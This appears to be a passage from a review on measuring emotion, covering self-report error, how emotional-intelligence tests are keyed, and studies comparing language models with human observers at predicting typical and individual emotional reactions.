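Choosing between words for similar emotions is harder. A person who feels joy and pride equally but may give only one answer has to choose arbitrarily. An observer who understood this perfectly and also had to give one word would match the person's choice half the time. If the list has no word for the feeling, the person has to pick the nearest substitute. Even with stories written for an experiment, readers in Tak and Gratch's study who chose from twenty categories picked the intended emotion only 65%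 of the time. People may find it easier to label their own feelings than a fictional character's, but real events are also messier than those stories.

The emotion words in a question can influence the rating as well as limit it. *Children's and Adolescent's Use of Context in Judgments of Emotion Intensity* acknowledges that asking how angry a pictured person was tied the answer to anger, even for participants who didn't think the person was angry. Similarly, a person who is asked how guilty they felt after an argument may report a little guilt because the question named it.

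### Whether an observer can be right against the experiencer

People may also lack insight into their feelings or hide them. These faults are the hardest to measure because the self-report must be compared with some other source. Lucas cites a review of many studies in which people's reports of their own wellbeing correlated 0.42 on average with reports by others who knew them. Noise in the reports lowers this correlation. If both kinds of report had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.60. The remaining disagreement doesn't show who was mistaken, since a friend sees only part of a person's life.

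The m-Path team found that social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, had only small and inconsistent effects on measurement error. But the team measured error by how much people contradicted themselves within seconds, a method that would miss someone who always hides their sadness.

Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing of people's statements about their own minds. On one view, a sincere statement settles what the person feels, so an observer who disagrees is wrong by definition. A weaker view treats the person as the best available witness, but one who can be mistaken.

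There are good reasons to defer to the person who had the emotion. Only they felt it, and they know things about their own life that no observer does. The alternatives also depend on self-reports. Researchers learn which changes in heart rate go with anger by asking people when they were angry, so it seems odd to trust heart rate over what people report. Observers may agree with one another only because they share an assumption, as the five readers of the funeral description presumably did.

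The first argument that self-reports can be corrected is that people contradict themselves. Someone who rates their happiness at 60 and a few seconds later at 70 can't have been exactly right both times. A defender of first-person authority can reply that the person knew how they felt and was merely clumsy with the slider. That may be true, but researchers compare the model's prediction with the rating, so an error in the rating still matters. Memory is a more serious problem for the strong version of first-person authority. If someone reports being calm before an exam and a month later remembers being terrified, an observer has to disagree with one of the two statements.

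A heart-rate measure calibrated on thousands of self-reports can still give grounds for doubting one of them. The doubt should usually be modest, because a racing heart may come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* warns that observers of behaviour can disagree widely about the same person and that some changes in emotion may not show at all.

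The weaker version of first-person authority fits this evidence better. An observer can be right when a particular self-report is wrong, but needs evidence about the person that the report doesn't already reflect, such as what they did next or said on other occasions. A language model given only a short account usually has nothing to set against the self-report except that account and general information about how people react. It might predict with high confidence that someone was sad at a funeral, but its confidence is not enough to overrule the self-report, because it would be just as confident about any other mourner who had written the same words.

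### What asking again can repair

Repeated measurement is most effective at reducing random noise. In *Affect in response to stressors and coping strategies*, a week-long study of borderline personality disorder, people rated ten pleasant feelings at each prompt. Any two of these ratings correlated only 0.39 on average. The formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.86 for all ten together, close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.87 for changes within a person. Their estimate for differences between people, with each person's ratings averaged over about 29 prompts, was above 0.99. A study can therefore measure differences in people's general cheerfulness much more precisely than changes in one person's mood from day to day.

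Asking people how they feel at the time of an event avoids most errors of memory, but this works only for events that happen while the study is running. Researchers cannot measure a feeling from last year again. If they repeat the question, the answers may agree because the person remembers their previous answer or still holds the same mistaken belief about the event.

Neither averaging repeated reports nor applying the attenuation formula corrects errors that stay the same from one report to the next. Ben will avoid the ends of the scale every time, and a missing word will still be missing at the next prompt. The formula treats anything a person does consistently as part of the true score. Lucas cites a warning by the psychologists Watson and Tellegen that averaging can even make the problem worse, because it reduces the noise but leaves the person's response style.

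Questioning people often, or with long questionnaires, can distort their answers. Lucas describes work he did with Baird in which people who rated their personality in several situations exaggerated the effect of each situation, compared with people who rated only one. Song et al. point out that participants tired by a long questionnaire may give much the same answer to every question, which makes the answers correlate more strongly with one another. A researcher who estimates reliability from those correlations would then overestimate the reliability of the self-reports, and attribute the participants' errors to the model.

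## What emotional-intelligence tests and average ratings measure

Emotional-intelligence tests measure skill in recognising, understanding and managing emotions. The psychologists who write them avoid the errors in self-reports by inventing a person and a situation and deciding which answer counts as correct, so nobody has to report how they felt. Language models score highly on these tests, and their ratings of stories, pictures and film clips are close to people's average ratings. Both results show that models are good at identifying typical reactions, but neither kind of study tests whether a model can predict a particular person's reaction.

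### One test question, from wording to score

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of this kind. One was the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), which has 42 questions of two or three sentences each. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief earns one point and the other answers earn none. The score is the proportion of questions answered correctly.

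The STEU's answers come from appraisal theory, in which each emotion has its own pattern of appraisals. Relief is the correct answer for Alfonso because something bad has ended. Joy would fit better if he had gained something good, and hope if the outcome were still uncertain. Regret and sadness would require the change to be bad for him. To choose relief, the test-taker has to assume that Alfonso himself minded the supervisor, because the question describes the supervisor only as unpleasant to work for.

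In six of the questions, test-takers work backwards from an emotion to its cause. In one, Quan is surprised while talking with his wife, and the options include her talking more than usual, telling a funny story and giving him unexpected news. A few other questions leave out the event and describe only the appraisal, such as a person reaching a goal through their own actions, which is the pattern for pride. A test-taker who had memorised a table of emotions and appraisals could answer these questions without imagining a particular person.

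### Where the correct answers come from

The STEU's answer key comes from a theory, so it is only as accurate as that theory. If most real people in Alfonso's position felt joy, the test would still count joy as wrong.

Other tests use an expert key, meaning that experts decided which answers were right. The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 questions about what somebody should do in an unpleasant situation. In one question, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four actions, such as concentrating on the work or trying to talk to people. Experts may know things about managing emotions that most people don't, but they are still observers who don't know the person in the situation.

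A test with a consensus key treats the answer most people choose as correct. Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, note that most performance-based tests of emotional intelligence derive their correct answers from the average answers of human participants. The best-known test associated with this method is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). In one question, Maria is overcome with shame and begins to feel worthless, and the test-taker completes the sentence "Then she felt..." by choosing from oppressed, depressed, ashamed, shy or frustrated.

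Suppose 60% of a large sample chose "depressed", 20% "ashamed", 10% "frustrated" and 5% each of the other two words. (These percentages are invented.) In one common form of consensus scoring, an answer earns the share of people who gave it, so "depressed" is worth 0.60. A person drawn at random from the same population would earn, on average,

*0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415*

A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.60. It outscores the average person because its answers match what most people say, and it would do so even if most people were wrong about how shame develops. A test-taker who correctly noticed something most people miss would lose marks.

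A model can also score far above the human average on tests with expert or theory-based keys without having any insight that the group as a whole lacks. If 60% of people choose the correct answer to each question, the average person scores 60%, but a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%.

In another of the five tests, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), a correct answer can be very different from an accurate self-report. In the regulation part, test-takers imagine an event at work and choose which two of four thoughts they would have. In one question, they have just finished a big project, and the boss complains that they neglected their other work. Accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering the client's praise earn full credit because they are helpful ways of handling the irritation. Someone who accurately reports that they would blame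 themselves and think about quitting over the boss's unfairness gets zero.

### The models' scores

Some of the earliest results came from the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which asks test-takers to describe in their own words how two people would feel in each of 20 scenarios. Scorers use a manual that assigns points to different emotional states. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), by Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 out of 100. In a French sample of 750 people, men averaged about 56 and women about 59.

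The original instructions ask test-takers to imagine their own feelings, so the researchers had to change them to ask the models how "a human" would feel. In one scenario, a boss tells an employee that their work is unacceptable. ChatGPT-4 answered that the employee might feel disappointed, embarrassed or even anxious, and could also feel defensive or hurt. These are sensible guesses about how people react to criticism, but a reader can't tell from them which of these feelings a particular employee had.

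GPT-4's results on the MSCEIT were uneven. Vzorin and colleagues gave it the Russian version three times, leaving out the sections with photographs. Human scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 for understanding emotions and between 103 and 110 for managing them. It scored only 85 to 88 on a scale about using emotions to help thinking, which includes questions about which feelings would be useful for a given activity.

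In the last run, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers, and two experts with degrees in psychology sorted the explanations by how logical they were. Nineteen of the answers were correct, but the experts judged the explanations for five of these meaningless. Some only restated the question. GPT-4 may produce its answers and explanations in different ways, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that it reached the answer through poor reasoning. But these cases show that one can't infer good reasoning about emotions from a correct answer alone.

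In a broader comparison, Schlegel and colleagues gave each test ten times to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people.

| Test | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU (what someone feels) | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends (which two emotions someone feels) | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
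| STEM (what someone should do) | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| GECo regulation (handling one's own emotions) | Helpful and unhelpful strategies | 86% | 56% |
| GECo management (handling other people's emotions) | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, in which most participants were students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, with short versions of the STEU and the STEM, to 467 people online, who averaged 62%. The models' lead may therefore be somewhat smaller than 25 points compared with a broader group of adults.

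The models also tended to succeed on the same questions as people. Across 105 questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. The models may have learned which answers are popular, which would lead them to go wrong where most people do. The correlation could also arise because some questions are badly written or harder for anyone to work out.

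A simpler worry is that the models had seen the tests during training, since the full lists of questions for some of them are online. Schlegel and colleagues found some evidence against this by having ChatGPT-4 write new questions, with answers, for all five tests. Human raters judged 88% of the new scenarios to be not very similar to any of the originals. The 467 participants did about equally well on the new tests (63%) and the old ones, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other, with an average correlation of 0.46. The new tests varied in quality, though, with people getting 93% right on the new STEM, which was too easy, and only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, which was very hard. ChatGPT-4 could evidently produce new situations and predict reasonably well what people would consider the right response, which takes more than repeating stored answers.

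Newer models may well score higher than these six. Even a perfect score, however, would tell us little about individuals.

### Why full marks require no knowledge of an individual

Alfonso, Surbhi, Maria and the criticised employee are fictional, so they can't report what they felt. A test without self-reports can't measure distinctive accuracy, because it contains no departures from the typical reaction for a model to predict. The STEU question asks what Alfonso is *most likely* to feel, which makes the typical reaction the right answer.

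Suppose 100 real people each had an unpleasant supervisor who had just left. Perhaps 70 would be mainly relieved. Some of the rest might worry about who was coming next, or feel sad because the supervisor had been hard on everyone but had protected their jobs. A model that answered "relief" for all 100 would get full marks on the STEU question but be wrong about 30 people. In the Social Accuracy Model's terms, it could have perfect normative accuracy and zero distinctive accuracy.

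Knowing typical reactions is arguably a real skill. People clearly differ in it, and the human average of 56% suggests that it isn't trivial. Any prediction about an individual also has to start with it. Someone who doesn't know that most people are relieved when a bad supervisor leaves won't recognise that a particular person's sadness is unusual, or think to ask about it. Schlegel and colleagues similarly argue that a model that fails at this kind of reasoning probably lacks what it needs to help people in health care or customer service.

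This reply is right about what is needed, but it doesn't show how accurately a model can predict individual reactions from typical ones alone. That depends on how much people differ. For Endler and Hunt's anxiety questionnaire, even exact knowledge of typical reactions would have predicted individual ratings poorly.

GEMOK-Blends supports a stronger reply, because its questions contain evidence about how one person reacted. In one, Rachel sees her favourite band. She feels like singing and dancing, her heart beats faster when she hears her favourite song, and she closes her eyes and wishes the moment would last forever. A test-taker who relied only on how people usually feel at concerts would ignore most of this text. The models' score of 85% suggests that they can use signs of emotion when a text provides them, which would help with real individuals too.

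But the psychologists who wrote about Rachel chose each sign to match a known pattern for the emotions in the answer. Real people leave out decisive details or mention things that suggest different emotions. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have a clear structure that real conversations lack, and that researchers still need to examine how well models use information about a person's personality, preferences and background.

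### Comparing a model with the average of a group

A second group of studies replaces the answer key with ratings from real participants. Tak and Gratch's first study, for example, used 200 invented stories. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, used film clips and pictures. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) used single words and pictures. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) compared how people and models infer emotions from descriptions of a situation. *Apathetic or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced EmotionBench, a collection of 428 situations that psychologists had used to provoke anger, fear, guilt and other negative emotions.

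| Study | Who gave the ratings | What they rated | What the researchers compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and Gratch | Readers, 1,521 responses in all | How the character in a story felt and saw the situation | Average rating of each story |
| Suominen | 519 people for 354 film clips; 124 others for 300 pictures | How the clip or picture made them feel | Average rating of each clip or picture |
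| Ogg and colleagues | Participants in earlier studies | The emotional qualities of words and pictures | Average rating of each word or picture |
| *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* | Participants who read the same descriptions as the models | Somebody else's emotions, appraisals or outcome | How often models and participants agreed |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,266 people | Their own mood before and after imagining a bad situation | Average change in mood |

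None of these studies tested whether a model could predict a participant's answer from information about that participant. Tak and Gratch's readers rated a fictional character's feelings, so their average shows what observers think the typical reaction is. The viewers in the Turku study reported their own feelings, so their average is a typical reaction in the sense used here, at least for people who watch short film clips online.

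### Where models match the average and where they don't

Models match average ratings best on how pleasant or unpleasant something is. GPT-4's average ratings of the 200 stories correlated 0.963 with the readers' averages for valence and 0.970 for happiness. Averaging removes the individual differences and errors that would otherwise lower these figures. Ogg and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models, whose ratings correlated with the human averages between 0.86 and 0.91 for happiness and between 0.59 and 0.81 for arousal.

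Surprise had the lowest correlation of the emotions in Tak and Gratch's study, at 0.671. GPT-4 rated the characters as much more surprised than the readers did, but it was good at judging how far a character had expected the event, with a correlation of 0.880. The difficulty seems to lie partly in how GPT-4 inferred surprise from expectation. Surprise correlated −0.66 with how expected the event was in GPT-4's ratings and −0.50 in the readers' ratings, so GPT-4 stuck more closely than the readers did to the textbook idea that unexpected events cause surprise.

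Tak and Gratch also trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to work out from the appraisal ratings which of twenty emotions the writers had intended each story to evoke. It was right 99.7% of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 56.6% of the time with the readers'. This comparison probably overstates GPT-4's advantage, because its eight ratings of each story were presumably very similar and the classifier may have learned to recognise individual stories. Still, GPT-4's ratings seem to have matched the writers' intentions more consistently than the readers' did. That is an advantage with invented stories, but events in people's own lives have no intended emotion to identify.

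Providing the person's appraisals also makes the task easier. In one experiment in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, people and models inferred emotions from an outcome and the person's appraisals. The models agreed with the participants about as much as the participants agreed with one another. But an observer usually doesn't know a real individual's appraisals. In a separate task, the models had to infer the appraisals from the emotion and the outcome. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with participants on whether the outcome suited the person's goals was 88.6%, slightly above the participants' agreement with each other (86.1%). However, this task gave the model the emotion, which is normally what one wants to predict.

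Models did worse on EmotionBench. Huang and colleagues used a questionnaire with ten positive and ten negative feelings, each rated from 1 to 5, so each total runs from 10 to 50. People and models filled it in once as a baseline and again after imagining themselves in a situation. The human participants covered about five situations for each of 36 themes, fewer than half of the 428 situations. Their positive total fell by 5.1 points on average and their negative total rose by 10.4. GPT-4's positive total fell by 27.6 points and its negative total rose by 22.2.

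Much of GPT-4's apparent oversensitivity in these figures comes from its baseline. Before being given anything to imagine, GPT-4 scored 49.8 for positive feelings and 10.0 for negative ones, almost the best mood the questionnaire allows, while the people scored 28.0 and 13.6.

| | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
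| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |

After the bad event, the positive totals were nearly the same, but GPT-4 still exaggerated the negative feelings by about 8 points. Its instructions may also have contributed to this exaggeration. GPT-4 was asked to imagine being the person in the situation and report its own mood, which isn't quite the same as predicting what people would say.

The baseline can't explain every mistake. In one situation, somebody buys a product and then learns that an acquaintance paid much less for it. People's negative feelings increased, as an earlier study had also found, but the GPT and LLaMA models' ratings of negative feelings decreased, so the models got the direction of the typical reaction wrong. These are older models, and newer ones may not make the same mistake, but high average correlations can hide such errors.

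### Whether a model beats a single viewer

The Turku study offers the most useful evidence about individuals, although Suominen didn't set out to predict individual reactions. The 519 participants watched clips, mostly from Hollywood films, and rated how strongly each made them feel particular emotions. Each person rated 9 or 10 of the 48 emotions and dimensions for 30 to 39 clips. Every clip received ten ratings per emotion. GPT-4.1 couldn't watch video, so it received eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. Suominen ran it ten times and averaged the results.

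The model's ratings across all 48 scales correlated 0.71 with the human averages for one set of clips and 0.77 for the other. For the pictures, which used only eight scales, the correlation was 0.80. In January 2026, Suominen repeated the test with a newer model, Grok 4.1, and got 0.65, 0.68 and 0.80. The model couldn't have memorised the ratings of the clips, because nobody had published them. The ratings of Ogg and colleagues' words and pictures were public, so models could have been trained on them.

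Suominen also calculated how well one viewer's ratings correlated with the average of the other viewers' ratings. The median correlation across the emotions was 0.43 for the first set of clips and 0.61 for the second. The model's median correlations with the human average were 0.65 and 0.79, and its correlation was higher than the single viewer's for more than 90% of the emotions.

The viewers were reporting their own emotions, so a viewer who laughs at a scene that frightens everybody else will have a low correlation with the group without having made a mistake. The model's ratings correlated more strongly with the group average than a single viewer's did, but that doesn't show that the model judges emotions better than a person does, or that it knew how any particular viewer felt.

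To compare the model with the leave-one-out baseline, one needs its correlation with individual viewers. Suominen doesn't report this, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If one viewer correlates 0.43 with the average of nine others, two individual viewers should correlate about 0.25 with each other. Call this number *r*. If viewers' ratings are about equally spread out, then

*correlation with one viewer = correlation with the average of ten × √((1 + 9r) / 10)*

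For the first set of clips, this gives the model an estimated correlation with one viewer of 0.65 × 0.57, or about 0.37, compared with 0.43 for the average of the other nine viewers. For the second set, *r* is about 0.43, and the model's estimated correlation is 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the average of the other viewers. As a check, the same values of *r* imply that two groups of five viewers should correlate at 0.62 for the first set and 0.79 for the second, which matches what Suominen found.

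So the model probably predicted an individual viewer slightly less well than nine other viewers did. These are estimates from medians, and the viewers had moving pictures and, in the first set of clips, sound, which the model lacked. Even a perfect predictor of the typical reaction would reach only √*r*, about 0.50 for the first set and 0.65 for the second. The model gave each clip a single rating for all viewers, so it could not predict how they differed.

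## Predicting a person's own ratings from that person's account

When people write about events in their own lives and rate how they felt, researchers can compare a model's predictions with both the writer's ratings and human readers' guesses. The best models come closer to the writer's ratings than a single reader usually does, but probably not quite as close as the pooled guesses of several readers. Much of this accuracy seems to come from what the writer included in the account.

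### GPT-4, the writer and five readers

Troiano and colleagues' collection, crowd-enVENT, includes the account of a funeral that left the writer proud. The researchers tried to collect unusual events to make the collection more varied. According to *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025), the writers rated what they remembered feeling at the time. Some of those memories may have shifted towards how such events usually feel.

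In their second study, Tak and Gratch gave GPT-4 the 1,200 texts that five readers had also rated. They used Krippendorff's alpha to compare its ratings on 21 appraisals with the writer's ratings and with the readers' average. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' average than to the writer's ratings on 20 of the 21 appraisals. For pleasantness, alpha was 0.911 with the readers' average and 0.803 with the writer's ratings. GPT-4's choice of emotion word was also closer to the word most readers had chosen than to the writer's. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4's answers reflect an average observer's view of emotional events.

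The table gives six of the appraisals and the average of all 21. The last column is an estimate, which the next part of this section explains.

| Appraisal | Writer and readers' average | Writer and GPT-4 | Readers' average and GPT-4 | One reader and another | One reader and GPT-4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.743 | 0.81 |
| Own responsibility | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.583 | 0.64 |
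| Own control | 0.481 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.419 | 0.42 |
| Effort | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.720 | 0.358 | 0.50 |
| Anticipated consequences | 0.295 | 0.158 | 0.352 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| Accepted consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The exception among the 21 appraisals is whether the writer accepted the consequences of the event. Agreement on this was close to 0.1 for every pairing, including between one reader and another. Tak and Gratch suggest that this kind of appraisal depends more on the individual. The wording may also have lowered agreement, because the statement is about whether the person could easily live with the event's "unavoidable consequences", which is hard to rate for an event such as a birthday party.

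### One reader is the fairer comparison

It is unfair to compare how well GPT-4 matches one writer's ratings with how well it matches the average of five readers' ratings, because almost any accurate predictor matches an average more closely than it matches one person.

It would be fairer to compare the writer with one reader. We can estimate GPT-4's agreement with one reader from Tak and Gratch's figures by treating alpha as roughly a correlation and using the formula for the film clips in the Turku study, with five readers in place of ten viewers. For pleasantness, the estimate is 0.911 × 0.89, or 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the writer. Across all 21 appraisals, the averages are 0.48 for one reader and 0.46 for the writer. The estimates could be off by a few hundredths, because alpha also penalises differences in spread and an average of five ratings is less spread out than a single rating.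 Still, most of the gap that Tak and Gratch found seems to come from averaging the readers' ratings.

Even if GPT-4's ratings are slightly closer to the readers' than to the writer's, that wouldn't show that it takes an observer's standpoint. GPT-4 and the readers worked from the same twenty or so words, whereas the writer had experienced the event. When a text leaves out something important, such as who ended a relationship, anyone relying on it is likely to make the same mistake.

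The same figures do support a different claim. Suppose GPT-4 agreed with writers only because it reached the conclusions that a very large group of readers would also have reached. Its expected agreement with the writer would then be

*(writer and readers' average) × (readers' average and GPT-4) / reliability of the readers' average*

The division corrects for having only five readers. For pleasantness, the expected agreement is 0.813 × 0.911 / 0.935, or 0.79, and the actual agreement was 0.80. Across the 21 appraisals, the expected agreement averages 0.42 and the actual agreement 0.46. So a large group of human readers would probably have worked out nearly everything GPT-4 got right about the writers.

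These shared conclusions include whatever the text reveals about the individual, so they aren't the same as the typical reaction. Because only one person experienced each event, nobody can calculate how much of the agreement is normative and how much is distinctive.

### How large the errors are

Ruder and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual readers on the same 1,200 texts. They calculated the root-mean-square error between each set of predictions and the writers' ratings on the five-point scale. Averaged over the 21 appraisals, the error was 1.45 for GPT-4 and 1.57 for the readers, and GPT-4 had the smaller error on every appraisal.

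GPT-4 lost this lead when the researchers added a question to the prompt about how confident the model was in its ratings. Its average error rose to 1.61, slightly worse than the readers'. Randomness doesn't seem to be the main cause of GPT-4's errors, since it mostly made the same ones each time. On a sample of 108 texts, the rank correlation between one run and another averaged 0.87 across the appraisals and reached 0.97 for pleasantness.

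Ruder and colleagues also pooled five answers by taking the most common rating. The readers' error fell to 0.99 and GPT-4's to 1.12, which would put five pooled readers ahead of the model. But these errors look too low, so the single-reader figures are safer to rely on. In the sample of 108 texts, two runs of GPT-4 typically differed by only 0.61. Removing all of that variation would lower an error of 1.61 to about 1.55, so pooling alone can't explain a fall to 1.12.

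An RMSE of 1.45 is large on a scale from 1 to 5. If the writers had used the five options equally often, answering 3 to every question would give an RMSE of 1.41. The alphas are not near zero, so GPT-4's ratings clearly contain information about the writers, but the ratings may be too spread out, like the guesses of Cronbach's teacher.

### CAREBench's longer accounts

Sun and colleagues published CAREBench in May 2026, partly because crowd-enVENT's texts are short. CAREBench's 1,000 accounts average about 95 words. People wrote them with help from a chatbot, which asked what had happened, what they had wanted or needed, how the situation had left them feeling, and whether anything else was important.

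Each writer then explained their appraisals in their own words by answering five questions:

- how much the event mattered (relevance)
- whether things went as expected (certainty)
- how it helped or hurt them (congruence)
- whether they felt in control (control)
- who or what was responsible (accountability)

After that, the writers rated 22 more specific statements on a five-point scale, rated how positive and how negative they felt, and chose emotion words from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the accounts, five observers read only the story and answered the same questions as they thought the writer would have.

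Sun and colleagues gave six language models the same task and told them to imagine being the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 performed best overall. All predictions are scored against the writers' own answers, and RMSE in this table is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal ratings (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
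| Strength of positive feeling (RMSE) | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Strength of negative feeling (RMSE) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Negative emotion words (F1 per account, higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotion words (F1 per account) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotion words (F1 per word) | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.475 |

Both models did better than the observers on appraisals, on the strength of feelings and on negative words. The lead on appraisals is the least impressive. On this scale, somebody who always chose the middle option would have an error of 0.354 if writers had used the five options equally often, which is slightly lower than either model's. (On some statements writers' answers bunched together, so the real figure for such a guess could be quite different.)

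Whether the models did worse than the observers on positive words depends on the measure. The models' F1 was lower when Sun and colleagues calculated it separately for each account, but slightly higher when they calculated it for each emotion word and averaged the results. One possible reason is that only 456 of the 1,000 writers reported any positive emotion. If correctly answering "none" for the other accounts scores 1, predicting a single positive word could reduce that score to 0.

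The results for individual words suggest that the models did add some emotions the writers had not reported. Claude picked the group of words for sympathy and compassion for 59% of the writers who had reported it, compared with 28% for the observers, but it was correct only 21% of the times it picked that group. The models also missed hope more often than the observers, who recognised it in 60% of the writers who had reported it, compared with 43% for Claude and 32% for GPT-5.2.

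### Control, certainty and responsibility

According to Sun and colleagues, models found control, certainty and accountability hardest to judge. Averaging their results for the separate statements gives these errors:

| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.408 | 0.387 | 0.385 |
| Certainty | 0.403 | 0.361 | 0.375 |
| Accountability | 0.388 | 0.348 | 0.393 |
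| Relevance | 0.378 | 0.349 | 0.344 |
| Congruence | 0.355 | 0.316 | 0.307 |

The pattern holds for both models, except that accountability was no harder than relevance for Claude. Sun and colleagues compare the pattern with child development, since children learn to judge whether an event matters and whether it is good or bad before they understand control and responsibility. They suggest that models may not yet have acquired the more advanced abilities.

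A simpler explanation is that the accounts contained less information about control and responsibility. The order of difficulty in the table was the same for the adult observers, who presumably have an adult's understanding of blame. The chatbot had asked the writers what they wanted and how they felt, but not who was responsible or whether they were in control. Giving the models the writers' own explanations of their appraisals also reduced the models' errors, which is consistent with the stories having lacked information. In Crowd-enVENT, readers agreed with one another much less about control than about pleasantness, which also supports this explanation.

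Responsibility is also the appraisal that mainly separates guilt from anger, so a model that predicts pleasantness well but responsibility poorly will often predict correctly that someone feels bad without identifying which emotion they feel.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Tak and Gratch found that readers' average ratings matched the writers' own ratings slightly better than GPT-4's did (average alpha of 0.50 versus 0.46). Sun and colleagues found that their best models beat human observers. Models had improved between the two studies, but the studies also measured human accuracy differently.

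Sun and colleagues scored each observer's guesses separately in CAREBench, and the observers' error of 0.389 is the average of those results. Combining the five guesses about each account would be more accurate, by an amount that depends on how far the observers disagree. The average of five guesses would match Claude's error of 0.357 if the observers' ratings of the same account had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. If they disagreed as much as crowd-enVENT's readers did, the standard deviation would be well above that.

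The same calculation applied to Tak and Gratch's figures gives an estimated agreement of 0.38 between the writer and one reader, well below GPT-4's 0.46. Their results, like those of Ruder and colleagues, suggest that GPT-4 does better than one reader and slightly worse than five readers together. CAREBench's results fit that pattern, although nobody seems to have tested pooled judgements there. This pattern explains why the studies seem to disagree about whether models outperform people, but it doesn't settle whether the models' accuracy is normative or distinctive, because an observer can beat a single reader simply by having fewer quirks.

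Sun and colleagues also had two evaluators compare answers to the five open questions for 100 of the accounts. The evaluators judged 57% of Claude's answers, 57% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of the observers' to be consistent with what the writer had said. But when choosing the single best answer, they picked the observers' slightly more often than Claude's (15.2% and 14.9%). The models wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to include something the writer had mentioned. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 62.5% of the judgements about consistency and 22% of the choices of a best answer.

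### Filling in a missing emotion word

People also describe their feelings without a researcher asking, as in online posts. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a test called EXPRESS from about 33,700 Reddit posts. They searched for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, replaced that word with a blank and asked language models to fill it in. The missing words included 251 different emotions.

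GPT-4o gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time. This is a strict standard, since "furious" counts as wrong if the writer put "angry". The researchers also checked whether the model's word and the writer's word were associated with the same basic emotions and were both positive or both negative. GPT-4o met this looser standard 39% of the time. Showing it four similar posts with their answers raised the two figures to 36% and 44%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them less accurate.

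It is hard to know whether 31% is poor without human readers' scores on the same blanks. For comparison, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with only 125 million parameters, gave the exact word 32% of the time. It was well suited to the format because its developers had trained it to fill in missing words. A model can evidently get a competitive score on this test by learning which words people usually put in such sentences, perhaps without working out how the writer appraised the event.

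Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's differed in their basic emotions or in whether they were positive or negative. Three specialists in emotion research judged which word fitted better, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and rated the two equally for 5. They reached no majority for the other 22.

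The specialists, like GPT-4o, had only the post to go on. Their preference for GPT-4o's word shows that it was plausible to an expert observer, but a plausible emotion can still be the wrong one, as with the five readers of the funeral description. The preference therefore does not establish that GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly harmless, or that it understood some writers better than they understood themselves. The specialists also agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts, which suggests that the text often left room for several different feelings.

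### Learning from observers' ratings

Developers often train emotion-recognition models on observers' ratings, and such a model can predict observers' ratings very well but the person's own ratings poorly. El-Tawil and colleagues' audio model lost almost all its accuracy on arousal when they switched from observers' ratings to the speakers' own. They also tested models that read transcripts of the same monologues, including two they had trained on observers' ratings of podcasts. These two models' valence predictions had concordances of 0.62 and 0.64 with observers' ratings of the monologues, but only 0.32 and 0.31 with the speakers' own ratings.

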